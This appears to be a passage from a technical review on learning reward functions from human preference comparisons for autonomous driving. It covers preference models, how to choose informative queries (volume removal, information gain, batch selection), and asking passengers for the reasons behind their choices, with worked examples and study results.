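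A fixed formula determines how much Bob, one of these passengers, dislikes acceleration and sickness. The learned weights were 0.81 on sickness and 0.06 on acceleration when Bob was not very prone to sickness, but 0.03 and 0.42 when he was highly prone to it. His formula was the same in both cases. Hard acceleration makes a passenger sick later on, so either feature can account for many of the same choices. Mo and colleagues warn against reading the learned weights as Bob's real priorities.

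They also repeated the experiment with only two features, leaving out either sickness or acceleration. Each of the two reduced versions produced the highest emotion score in four of the nine cases, and the full version in only one. The ranking is uncertain because there were four test drives per case, but adding relevant features did not guarantee better driving.

Another simulated passenger, Zoey, enjoys speed until her sickness reaches a threshold, after which nothing else matters to her. In the most susceptible case, the learned controller crossed the threshold in one of its four test drives, for under eight seconds, and Zoey's average score fell from 0.75 to −33. The penalty was deliberately enormous. In a weighted sum, a little more speed can make up for a little more sickness, but a passenger like Zoey wants a limit on sickness. That limit belongs outside the sum, as safety limits do.

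### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

So far, we have assumed that the passenger compares the total reward of one clip with that of the other. Nearly all work on learning from comparisons assumes this, including that of Sadigh and colleagues. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that it is wrong. In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before it crashes. In the other clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first car has lost no reward yet and the second has, so a person who only added up rewards would prefer the first clip, even though that car is about to hit the wall.

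Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far a clip departs from the best driving possible. Let V(s) be the most reward that anyone could still earn from situation s onwards. When the outcome of each action is certain, their measure is

regret(ξ) = V(start) − [w·Φ(ξ) + V(end)],

and people tend to choose the clip with less regret, with the same softmax errors as before. (Unlike the regret that scores the car's learning, this one describes how a person judges a clip.) When both clips start from the same situation, V(start) cancels, and the two models disagree only about whether people take into account where each clip leaves the car.

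That can reverse a choice. Suppose the car comes up behind a lorry. In one clip it stays behind, for a reward of 2.0, and in the other it pulls out to overtake, for 1.5. After the clips end, the best driving can earn another 3.0 from behind the lorry or another 5.0 from the open lane. If the passenger adds up only the rewards in the clips, they choose to stay behind with probability 0.62. If they look ahead, the totals are 5.0 and 6.5, and the probability drops to 0.18. If the passenger then chose to overtake, software that assumed summed reward would underestimate how much they care about the gap.

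Knox and colleagues tested the two models with 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared routes for a delivery van on a grid. The researchers had taught participants how much each kind of road, coin and obstacle was worth, so the true reward was known. The summed-reward model gave people's answers an average probability of about 0.54, and the regret model about 0.57, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. The gap is modest, but learning with the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often when there were few answers to learn from. With plenty of answers, both models did well.

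They also compared what unlimited answers would reveal under each model. If people choose by regret, their answers are always enough to recover a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one. If people choose by summed reward, they may not be. For example, suppose a gamble wins some amount or loses 10 with equal chance, and a safe option is worth 0. Someone who adds up rewards without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, so these rankings can't show whether the gamble is worth taking, which it is only when the prize is 11. Errors help because people make fewer of them when the difference in reward is large, so the error rate shows how large the difference is.

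Comparing two equally long clips also cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for each second of driving. One extra point per second, for example, raises both totals by the same amount. But on a trip that ends on arrival, enough points per second would make it best never to arrive. This matters less for a planner that always looks a fixed few seconds ahead, as in the driving experiments here, because the constant adds the same amount to every option.

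*SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model assumes people know, or can estimate, how much worse each action is than the best one available, and proposes a model between summed reward and regret. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses another model, introduced by Marklund and Van Roy in 2024, which adds the reward in the clip to the value the person anticipates from the point where it ends. This seems to describe passengers well, since their view of a clip may depend on what they expect the car to do next, whether or not that would be the best action.

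These models also differ in how they account for luck. If a car overtakes on a blind bend and happens to meet nobody, the clip ends well, and a person who judges by results will like it. Knox and colleagues define regret under uncertainty so that it measures the decision, not the luck, which makes this a bad clip. Judging the decision is much more useful for a system learning to drive.

### Changing the question

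Researchers can also try to influence people to choose the way a preference model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with similar delivery routes in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Teaching people to calculate either summed reward or regret clearly moved their answers towards the model they were taught. Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers towards summed reward, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference in the same task, perhaps because people were already judging that way. In one experiment, untrained people followed regret more closely than people trained in summed reward followed summed reward.

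Getting people to follow a preference model did not always improve the learned reward function. People trained in summed reward gave answers that fitted that model better but produced a worse reward function than untrained people's answers did, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the information that summed reward leaves out. Training in regret improved the learned reward function, but it was tiring, and the habit did not carry over to a new task. The groups in the training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people each, and all of them scored routes by rules they had just learned rather than by how they themselves would like to be driven.

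For a car, the safest response is probably to change the clips so that both run until the manoeuvre is over and the car has settled into similar traffic at a similar speed. What happens next is then worth about the same in each, so summed reward and regret predict nearly the same choice, and the software can keep using summed reward, which is the simpler model.

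## Which pair of trajectories should the car show next?

A comparison between two clips can provide at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. It usually provides much less because people make mistakes, and some pairs provide nothing. Suppose one clip is both faster and roomier than the other, with feature differences ψ = (1, 1). Each of our three passengers has weights that add up to one, so all three gain 1 from that clip and choose it with probability 0.73. Their answers can't help the car tell them apart. A car that picked pairs at random would ask many questions like this, and many others whose answers it could have predicted from earlier ones. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues found that random questions performed poorly because so many were redundant.

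Ideally, the car would plan all its questions in advance, choosing each one to suit the answers before it. A plan for ten questions would have to specify 1,023 possible questions, one for every possible history of answers. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore use greedy selection, in which the software scores candidate pairs by how much a single answer should reveal, shows the pair with the highest score, updates the belief and repeats. How well this works depends on how the software calculates the score.

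### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues' 2017 algorithm used a score called volume removal. It measures how much of the belief disappears when Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability of the person's answer, before the rescaling. The belief starts with a total of one. After answer q, the total is P̄(q), the probability of that answer averaged over the belief, so the answer has removed 1 − P̄(q). The car doesn't know which answer it will get, so it takes the expected value:

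expected volume removed = Σ P̄(q) (1 − P̄(q)) = 1 − Σ P̄(q)².

For the pair from the last section, with differences (−1, 2), the three passengers choose A with probabilities 0.80, 0.62 and 0.40. The average probability is 0.609 for A and 0.391 for B, so the score is 1 − 0.609² − 0.391² = 0.476.

When the weights are continuous, the software averages over random samples from the belief and looks for the pair that minimises

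Σ_q ( Σ_w P(q | w) )²,

where the inner sum runs over the samples. For questions with two options, Bıyık shows that this is the same as maximising the volume that the less revealing answer would remove. Either way, the score is highest when the two answers are equally likely.

A question removes less volume the more questions the car has already asked. Sadigh and colleagues used this property, called submodularity, to prove that the volume greedy selection removes can't fall too far short of what the best possible plan would remove.

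### The best question is no question

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal has a basic flaw, because no question scores higher than one with two identical clips. With K options, the average probabilities of the answers add up to one, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/K and the score is at most 1 − 1/K. If all the options are the same, everyone chooses each with probability 1/K, and the score reaches this maximum.

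In the example, two identical clips score 0.5, higher than the useful pair's 0.476. All three passengers would pick between the identical clips at random, so either answer halves the car's belief in each passenger. This removes half of the volume, but rescaling restores exactly the belief the car had before. The guarantee for greedy selection has the same weakness. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that the guarantee applies to the belief before rescaling and so is little guide to how much the car learns.

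The proof depends on the answer probabilities adding up to one. They don't under the simplified likelihood from the last section, min(1, exp(w·ψ)), which equals 1 for both answers when the clips are identical. An identical pair therefore removes no volume and gets the worst possible score, so the flaw comes from combining volume removal with the softmax.

Volume removal had often worked in practice even with the softmax. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the way the software searches for a good pair. It makes small improvements to a starting guess and tends to stop at a pair that is the best only among similar pairs, which makes a better question than the pair a more thorough search would have found.

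Nearly identical clips are also a problem. Suppose the car is learning how fast a passenger likes to merge, and every speed from 20 to 30 mph is equally likely. It could halve the range by asking whether the passenger prefers merging at 24.9 or 25.1 mph, but hardly anyone could answer that.

### Information gain

*Asking Easy Questions* proposes information gain instead, the expected reduction in the car's uncertainty about the weights. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one possibility is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The belief about the three passengers starts with an entropy of 1.58 bits. Information gain can be calculated from the answers alone:

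information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w).

The first term is the car's uncertainty about what the passenger will say. The second is the passenger's own uncertainty, or how unpredictable the answer would be even to someone who knew the weights. A good question is therefore one the passenger can answer confidently but whose answer the car can't predict.

For the pair with differences (−1, 2), the car's uncertainty is 0.966 bits and the passengers' average uncertainty is 0.882 bits, so the gain is 0.084 bits. For identical clips, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The table also includes the one-sided pair from the start of this section and a pair with a stark choice between speed and gap.

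| Differences (speed, gap) | Chance of choosing the first clip: defensive, middling, hurried | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.73, 0.73, 0.73 | 0.393 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 0.80, 0.62, 0.40 | 0.476 | 0.084 |
| (−3, 3) | 0.86, 0.50, 0.14 | 0.500 | 0.274 |

Volume removal gives the stark choice the same score as two identical clips, whereas information gain ranks the stark choice first. Information gain takes little extra computation, since both scores use the same samples and answer probabilities.

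How well information gain identifies easy questions depends on how well the softmax describes the person. If the software assumes too high a β, it will treat close choices as easy. The model also considers only the difference in reward, so it ignores other things that make a clip hard to judge, such as a confusing camera angle.

Greedy selection has no firm guarantee under information gain. The 2019 paper claimed that it would gain at least 63% as much information as the best series of questions of the same length, but the 2020 paper dropped the claim. Such a guarantee requires diminishing returns whatever the person answers, but the information expected from a question can rise after a surprising answer. If the car is 90% sure that a passenger prefers defensive driving and the passenger then chooses a hurried trajectory, the next question may yield more information than it would have before.

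### Simulated and real answers

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on a simulated car, two simulated robots and an abstract control problem. For each task, they drew 100 random sets of true weights, simulated noisy answers, and chose questions from 500,000 random pairs. Information gain brought the learned weights closer to the true ones with fewer questions on all four tasks. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes answering its questions, especially the early ones. Information gain also did better when the software constructed its own clips, which the researchers tried on three of the four tasks. This second test matters because choosing from a fixed list might put volume removal at a disadvantage, since a complete search finds the nearly identical pairs that a local search would miss.

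They then tested the questions on 15 people with the simulated car and a simulated tossing robot, and on 12 people with a real robot arm. Everyone answered 30 questions per task, 15 chosen by each method and shuffled together. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < .005). They also reported that fewer of these questions showed pairs they couldn't tell apart, and the difference was significant for the car (p < .05) and the tossing robot (p < .005).

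At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants saw one trajectory optimised for each set of learned weights. On average, they preferred the one based on the weights learned using information gain (p < .05). This is weaker evidence than the ratings of ease, because it depends on a single pair of trajectories per task. The researchers had also asked participants to rank the features beforehand to encourage consistent answers, and a passenger in a real car might answer less consistently.

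The ten-person study in the last section used volume removal to choose pairs. With a better score, the car might have learned to drive sensibly from fewer than 70 answers.

### Letting people say "about equal"

When two clips seem equally good, forcing a choice produces a random answer. *Asking Easy Questions* therefore also tests a third option, "about equal". (Saying "I don't know" may mean something else and needs its own model.) The researchers assume that people notice a difference in reward only if it is large enough, and write δ for this threshold. If d = w·ψ is the advantage of clip A, the probabilities are

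P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − d)),

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + d)),

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) P(A) P(B).

When δ is zero, the passenger never answers "about equal" and the model is the ordinary softmax. With δ = 1 and the (−1, 2) pair, the defensive passenger chooses A 60% of the time, B 8% and "about equal" 32%. For the hurried passenger, the figures are 20%, 35% and 45%. The expected information gain is about 0.10 bits, slightly more than the 0.08 bits from a forced choice under the softmax.

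In the simulations, the "about equal" option reduced mistakes and sped up learning under both scores. It also partly fixed volume removal's flaw. With three possible answers, two identical clips no longer make every answer equally likely, so an identical pair is no longer the best question. Learning was still faster with information gain. To find out whether the option helped only by avoiding mistakes, the researchers discarded the "about equal" answers in one set of runs. Learning slowed on three of the four tasks, so the answers themselves were informative. The threshold δ will differ from person to person, but the option still helped when the software had to learn δ along with the weights.

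### When to stop asking

Passengers will tire of questions long before the car is certain about their weights. The rule in *Asking Easy Questions* assigns each question a penalty, subtracts it from the information gain, and stops when the result is negative for every remaining question. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, for example, the car would ask about the (−3, 3) pair but not the (−1, 2) pair.

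The argument for stopping relies on diminishing returns. If the best single question isn't worth asking now, later questions will on average be worth no more, so a longer series would only add to the loss. This holds for any series fixed in advance. But when the first answer can determine the second question, two questions together are sometimes worth asking even though neither is on its own, so the rule can stop slightly too early.

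The penalty for asking can depend on the question. In one experiment, the researchers gave a smaller penalty to questions whose clips differed mainly in one feature, because people may find such pairs easier to interpret. They set the overall size of the penalty using 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others, and the rule stopped asking questions close to the best moment. For a real passenger, the designer would have to judge how many bits of information justify ten seconds of the passenger's attention, because this can't be derived mathematically.

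### Asking in batches

The software takes time to choose a good question because, after every answer, it has to sample the new belief and then search for the next pair. In a study with a robot arm by Bıyık and colleagues, generating each question took about 45 seconds, and several participants complained about the wait. Batch selection samples and searches once for several questions, which the person then answers in a row.

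The simplest batch is the ten pairs with the highest individual scores, but these are often near copies of each other. In the running example, asking about the (−3, 3) pair once yields 0.274 bits, but asking twice yields only 0.46 bits in total because the second answer partly repeats the first. The questions in a batch should therefore be both informative and different from each other. Checking every possible batch is infeasible, since there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from a shortlist of 200.

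Bıyık and colleagues compared several shortcuts. One, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar questions on the shortlist and drops the less informative one until ten remain. Another uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that makes sets of similar items unlikely. For a batch of two, its simplest form is

P(batch) ∝ g₁² g₂² (1 − s²),

where g₁ and g₂ are the information gains of the two questions and s is their similarity, from 0 to 1. Two copies of the same question have s = 1 and so zero probability. The software builds a batch by starting with one question and repeatedly adding whichever raises this probability most.

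In simulations with 100 random sets of weights, the determinantal method learned fastest on four of five tasks, including driving, and successive elimination learned fastest on the fifth. Taking the ten highest-scoring questions was generally the worst method. In *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019) prove that a slower version of the search finds a batch whose probability is within a factor of eᵏ of the best, where k is the batch size. This is a weak guarantee, since the factor is about 22,000 for ten questions.

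Batches of ten cut the average time to generate a driving question from 36 seconds to about 3. Part of this saving came from the batch methods choosing from clips prepared in advance, while the one-at-a-time method constructed new ones. But later questions in a batch can't take account of the earlier answers, so larger batches need more questions to learn the same amount. Bıyık and colleagues suggest starting with small batches, since the first answers change the belief most, and making them larger as learning continues.

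### Questions that change the driving

A passenger cares how the car drives, and very different weights can lead to the same driving. In the lane-change example, merging well behind is best for any speed weight below about 0.42. So the answer to a question that separates a weight of 0.1 from one of 0.3 tells the car more about the weight but doesn't change the manoeuvre.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed an earlier alternative in 2020, which Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. The software looks for two plausible sets of weights whose best trajectories would each be a poor choice under the other set, and shows those two trajectories. Of our three passengers, it would pick the defensive and hurried ones, because each would lose 0.36 of reward from the other's favourite manoeuvre. That is a total of 0.72,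 compared with 0.18 for the defensive and middling passengers. The car would therefore ask about merging ahead and merging well behind. This method can be slow, because the software has to work out the best trajectory for every set of weights it considers.

Ellis and colleagues avoid this by letting the designer choose a measure of how similarly two sets of weights behave, such as whether they rank a list of trajectories in the same order. The software then looks for the question whose answer should, on average, make two random samples from the belief agree most. Once all the remaining weights imply the same ranking, further questions have no value, however uncertain the weights still are. The list can come from the situations the car will drive in, even if the questions use a simulator. In three tests where the learned reward had to transfer to a new setting, this approach beat information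 gain by up to 85%. The tests used simulated answers, and none involved driving. One was synthetic, one had a robot arm feeding a patient, and one involved judging the quality of online comments.

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, by Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), applies a similar idea during a drive. At each moment, the software calculates how much the answer to a question can be expected to improve its driving, and asks only if the improvement exceeds a threshold. The options in each question are immediate actions, such as slowing down behind a car or moving right to overtake it.

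The lane-change example shows how this differs from information gain. With no evidence, the car should merge just behind, which gives every passenger a reward of 0.65. The car can first ask the passenger to choose between merging ahead and merging well behind. With β = 5, either answer is strong enough evidence for the car to adopt the chosen manoeuvre, which raises the expected reward to 0.686, so the question is worth 0.036. With β = 1, the answer still provides about 0.015 bits, but the question is worth nothing because the car would merge just behind whatever the passenger said. But looking only one answer ahead can be short-sighted. Three identical answers in a row would change the manoeuvre even at β = 1, yet a car that values each question separately would never ask the first.

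Myers and colleagues tested the method on 22 people, who stated their preferred speed and lane and then answered questions online during simulated drives. The researchers compared the method with asking at random moments and with asking whenever the value of the car's best action was uncertain.

| Measure (average) | Expected improvement | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
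| Share of time in preferred lane | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated questions | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" (of 7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The method had the best average on every measure. Participants rated it significantly above random questioning on all of them, but significantly above the uncertainty method only for asking at important moments. The experiment didn't compare the method with information gain, so it doesn't show which score suits passengers better. The method also assumes that people answer immediately, which Myers and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic in city traffic.

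Information gain remains common in recent work. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) keeps it as the score but replaces the single β with a separate value for each feature, so the software can direct a person's attention to some features and account for the person neglecting others. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes it practical for rewards that are neural networks, by finding a computationally feasible way to sample their many parameters. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) searches a space of robot behaviours and asks people to rank several at once.

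*CRED* (2026) is closer to the behaviour-based methods. It generates trajectories from different weights in the belief, so the clips show how the robot might really behave, and it also designs the scene. For a lane change, the software could choose how fast the other vehicle approaches as well as how the car responds. The scene matters because on an empty road every trajectory leaves the same gap. All three passengers would then tend to choose the fastest one, and the car would learn little about how they want it to drive in traffic.

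## What is gained by asking why?

If one clip shows a car driving faster and leaving more space around other cars, a defensive passenger and a hurried one will usually both choose it, so asking why they chose it reveals more about their preferences than the choice itself. In their 2018 paper, Basu and colleagues therefore had the car ask for the reason after each comparison. They called this question a feature query, and the comparison and question together a rich query.

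The idea had precedents. In 2006, Raghavan, Madani and Jones asked people about features as well as labels while training classifiers, and in 2011, Cakmak and Thomaz used similar questions to teach skills to robots.

### From a reason to a likelihood

After the passenger chooses a clip, the car asks which feature is "most responsible for the difference in your preference" between the two. The passenger picks one feature from the list, which had seven entries in the 2018 experiments.

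To learn from the answer, the software needs the probability of each reason given the weights. Basu and colleagues assume that people consider how much each feature contributed to the difference in reward, and tend to name the one that contributed most. A feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the clips. Writing Δᵢ for the difference in feature i, the formula is another softmax:

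P(reason i | w) = exp(βF wᵢ |Δᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(βF wⱼ |Δⱼ|).

The rationality coefficient for reasons, βF, can differ from the one for comparisons, βC, because people may be better at one task than the other.

The formula assumes that passengers name what made the difference between these two clips. Even someone who cares most about the gap should therefore answer "speed" if the gaps are almost the same. Real passengers may instead name whatever they usually care about.

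A reason can be much more informative than a choice. Naming one of seven features can provide up to 2.8 bits, compared with at most one bit for choosing between two options. If the passenger names the gap, it probably contributed more than each of the other six features, so one answer is also evidence about six trade-offs.

### When everyone prefers the same clip

Suppose clip A is faster than clip B by 1 and its gap is larger by 2. The table shows how the three passengers would answer with both coefficients set to 1, and what the car would infer if the passenger chose A and gave the gap as the reason.

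| Passenger | Chance of choosing A | Belief after A | Chance of naming gap | Belief after A and "gap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Middling | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Hurried | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The passenger's choice barely changes the belief about which type of passenger they are, but their reason makes the defensive type more than twice as probable as the hurried type. If they had said "speed", the probability of the hurried type would have risen to 0.49 and that of the defensive type would have fallen to 0.18.

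The comparison alone has an expected information gain of about 0.006 bits, and the reason alone 0.084 bits. The second figure is the same as for the earlier comparison in which one clip was slower by 1 and left 2 more gap. With two features, the chance of naming the gap is

1 / (1 + exp(−(2w_gap − w_speed))),

which is also the chance of choosing the slower, roomier clip in that earlier pair. Asking why therefore turns a pair with an obvious winner into a trade-off between its two advantages, and the passenger doesn't have to watch another clip.

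### Are the choice and the reason separate evidence?

To combine the two answers, Basu and colleagues multiply their probabilities:

P(choice, reason | w) = P(choice | w) × P(reason | w).

This treats the answers as independent given the weights, so someone who already knew the weights could not predict the reason any better by also knowing the passenger's choice. The researchers describe this as a design choice that allows for people who misjudge which clip is better but still identify the feature that matters.

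The assumption leads to errors when the features favour different clips. Suppose A is slower than B by 1 but leaves a gap larger by 2, and the passenger chooses A. The gap is A's only advantage, so naming it as the reason should not change the belief further. The formula still treats the reason as new evidence and moves the belief from 0.44, 0.34 and 0.22 to 0.54, 0.33 and 0.14. It also assigns a sizeable probability to the passenger choosing A and naming speed, even though speed is a reason to choose B.

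Basu and colleagues mention an alternative in which the reason depends on the choice. A feature is then a probable reason only if it favoured the chosen clip, that is, if its weighted difference has the right sign. In this example, once the passenger had chosen A, the reason would certainly be "gap", so hearing it wouldn't change the belief. But if a passenger mistakenly picks the clip that is worse on both features, no feature favours it, and the model can't assign a sensible probability to any reason.

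The formula for reasons also fails when a weight is negative, because it takes the absolute value of the difference but not of the weight. Suppose the software measures closeness to other cars instead of gap, so that the defensive passenger's weight becomes −0.8. With the clips 2 apart in closeness and 1 apart in speed, the chance of naming closeness, the feature this passenger minds most, would be 14% when it should be 80%. Using |wᵢΔᵢ| instead solves the problem. Basu and colleagues do take the absolute value of the whole product in the formula they use to estimate βF, so the other version may be a misprint.

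### Simulated passengers

For their simulations, the researchers combined their 19 plausible reward functions with 40 traffic situations to make a pool of 7,000 questions. Using 20 sets of true weights, they compared rich queries with plain comparisons over up to 40 questions, which they chose by volume removal.

In the first experiment, the simulated passengers made no errors and the software assumed none. Rich queries did better on all four measures of learning. The advantage was clearest in the probability of the true weights (p < .0001) and weakest in the dot product between true and learned weights (p = .02). Regret was also lower (p < .01), so the learned weights produced better driving.

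The researchers then added errors at roughly the rates they measured in a small pilot with real people, and ran each condition 100 times for each set of weights. Rich queries again did better on every measure (p < .0001), but with so many simulated runs, even a small difference would be highly statistically significant.

The software might also misjudge how reliable a passenger's reasons are. To test this, the researchers fixed its estimate of that reliability, βF, at 2.5 and varied the simulated passengers' reasons from almost random to almost perfect. The estimate was cautious, since the pilot had suggested a true value of 3.8. As the reasons became more reliable, learning improved from about the level of plain comparisons to about the level of error-free answers. The test was fairly lenient, because the passengers still answered every comparison perfectly, and those answers could correct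 much of the damage from bad reasons.

### Ten students

The user study had ten participants, all students with at least a year's driving experience. Each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 rich queries, and could skip any follow-up they were unsure about. When they judged the resulting driving, they chose the car trained with rich queries 74% of the time and rated it higher on all four scales.

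This is good evidence that the method as a whole worked for these students. But ten people made all the choices, and the paper does not mention varying which method they used first, so practice may have contributed to the result. Participants also described the car that asked for reasons as more intelligent and trustworthy, but this is weaker evidence because they knew which car had asked.

The comparison gave both methods the same number of clip pairs but not the same number of answers, since 20 rich queries can require 40 answers. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount of the passenger's time. The second answer may add little time, because the passenger has already watched the clips. In a car-racing study, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), people averaged 7.9 seconds per question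 when they also judged whether each clip was safe, and 7.1 seconds when they gave only a preference. Feature queries could take longer, though, because choosing among seven features is harder than judging whether a car has left the road.

### Easier pairs or clearer thinking?

In the pilot, the researchers estimated βC at 5.65 with feature queries and 1.6 without, a gap that surprised them. Having to give a reason seemed to make people better at choosing. Participants in the main study thought so too, giving an average of 6.3 out of 7 to the statement that feature queries had improved their ability to compare.

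Basu and colleagues offer another explanation. The two methods chose different pairs of clips, and the clips for rich queries tended to differ only slightly and in a few features. Such pairs may be easier to compare, in which case the follow-up question would not have made anyone more accurate.

Part of the difference may also come from the units of β, though the researchers do not suggest this. If people chose the better clip 85% of the time under both methods, β would be 1.6 if the clips typically differed by 1.08 in reward, but 5.65 if they differed by 0.31. Smaller differences in reward between the clips can therefore produce a larger β even if people are no more accurate.

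The same problem affects the simulations with errors. The researchers report that they gave each method its own βC, based on the pilot. But the caption of one figure, read with the definitions in the text, gives plain comparisons a value of 5 and rich queries 2. This is the reverse of the pilot, so the two labels appear to be swapped. Basu's dissertation repeats the caption unchanged.

If the labels are swapped, the simulated passengers made much more reliable comparisons when they answered rich queries, and some of the advantage of rich queries came from that reliability. When one clip is slower by 1 and leaves 2 more gap, raising βC from 2 to 5 increases the information gain from 0.24 to 0.60 bits without any follow-up question. If the caption is right, rich queries did better despite less reliable comparisons, which would be more impressive. The error-free experiment avoids this issue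 because both methods received perfect answers, so it is the best evidence that reasons are useful in themselves, at least when people know exactly why they prefer something.

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to show real people the same pairs with and without the follow-up. *Asking Smarter Questions* comes closer to this than the 2018 study. In its method, the robot tells the person which feature it is unsure about before they compare two trajectories. Twelve people taught a simulated robot arm to carry coffee, both with and without being told the feature, and with two ways of choosing the questions. Telling people the feature improved the learned reward (p < .001), made the questions easier (p = .002) and reduced workload (p = .002). The better way of choosing questions also improved the learned reward but did not affect workload.

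This suggests that directing people's attention helps them compare, and a feature query may have the same effect. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the software also used the explanation to choose pairs and interpret the answers. A narrow focus also has disadvantages. Some participants were unsure how to weigh the named feature against the others, or preferred to balance the features themselves. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved quickly and then got worse, because the answers contained no information about how that feature should trade off against the rest.

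### "I don't know"

Reasons are harder to give than choices, so Basu and colleagues also let people skip the feature query, in which case the software used only the comparison. In their model, a passenger skips when all the features contribute about equally. With seven features, equal contributions would give each about a 14% chance of being named, and the passenger skips if every feature's chance is between about 8% and 21%. They set this range using another pilot study.

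The researchers tried two versions. In one, passengers could skip but the software chose its questions as if they never would. In the other, the software used the model of skipping to avoid questions that passengers were likely to skip. They ran each version 100 times for a single set of true weights and reported these results after 40 questions.

| Condition | Probability of the true weights | Total probability of similar weights |
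|---|---|---|
| Passengers must give a reason | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| They can skip; the software ignores this when choosing questions | 0.016 | 0.8 or 0.9 (the paper gives both) |
| They can skip; the software allows for this when choosing questions | 0.003 | 0.23 |

Skipping helped because it removed answers that were mostly noise. But giving the software a more accurate model of the passenger made learning much worse, about as bad as with plain comparisons. Basu and colleagues conclude that volume removal seems to work badly with this model, but they do not explain why.

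A plausible explanation, which goes beyond theirs, is that the software selected questions people could only just answer. The model of skipping affects which questions the software chooses, so the harm probably came from that choice. Volume removal favours questions that passengers can only guess at, and the model of skipping excludes the worst of these. That leaves questions just past the threshold, where passengers give a reason but are still mostly guessing. For example, if one feature has a 21% chance of being named and the other six share the rest equally, the reason removes an expected volume of 0.852, barely less than the 0.857 for a completely random answer.

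The number of possible answers may also have distorted the scores. A comparison with a reason has 14 possible answers, and a comparison without one has two. If answers are random, the first removes 0.93 of the volume and the second 0.50, though the car learns nothing from either. The software would therefore avoid questions that passengers might skip, even when the comparison was valuable.

If either explanation is right, choosing questions by information gain should reduce the harm. Bıyık and colleagues found that an "about equal" option helped under both scores, but their software learned from that answer. The 2018 software discarded "I don't know" answers, even though they are evidence that no feature dominated. The 2018 result may also not hold in general, because it came from only one set of true weights.

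### Reasons need features people understand

A passenger can only name a feature they understand. The 2018 list was suitable because people can recognise speed or distance to other cars in a clip. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that features won't always be this easy to understand, particularly when a neural network learns them from sensor data. For example, the features that Katz and colleagues' network learned had no names that a driver could have picked from a list.

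A list can also lack the passenger's real reason. Someone who dislikes a clip because a lorry blocks the view ahead may choose "distance to other cars" as the nearest match, and the car will learn to leave more room everywhere. An "I don't know" option doesn't solve this, since the passenger does know. A "none of these" option might be more useful, because designers could see from how often it was chosen that the list was missing something.

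Software can measure even a familiar feature differently from the way a person judges it. A gap that seems generous in a traffic jam may seem dangerous on a motorway. To address this, *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) has people teach each feature separately. The person sees two situations and says which better respects the feature, whatever they think of the situations overall. They can also call the two equivalent, which teaches the software which differences to ignore. If a feature doesn't depend on context, the person can say so and skip the extra questions.

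Asking people about every feature in every pair would soon burden them. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a reward model built from concepts people can understand, such as helpfulness and correctness. Labelling every concept for every pair takes too much work, so the method requests only the labels with the highest expected information gain. A car could likewise ask why only when the reason was likely to be more useful than another comparison.

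### Learning from what people leave out

When people explain a choice, they usually mention what mattered and leave out what didn't. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use this to learn more from each answer. People choose between two options and describe the features that mattered, and the software treats the other features as irrelevant for that pair. It then creates new examples by swapping the values of the irrelevant features and keeping the person's preference the same.

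Suppose a passenger prefers the clip that is 1 unit faster and leaves 2 units more gap, but mentions only the gap. The software swaps the speeds and adds an imaginary comparison in which the passenger prefers a clip that is 1 unit slower and leaves 2 units more gap. With two features, this has the same effect on the belief as Basu's formula for reasons. With more features, the method makes a much stronger inference. If a passenger mentions one feature out of seven, the other six can be swapped in 63 ways, and each adds another example. If the passenger left out a feature only because it mattered a little less, every example that swaps it could be wrong in the same way.

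Peng and colleagues tested the method on choosing mushrooms and booking flights. Their full method also asked people which of the two options they preferred on each feature. It learned more accurate rewards from fewer examples than plain comparisons did, especially when only a few features mattered.

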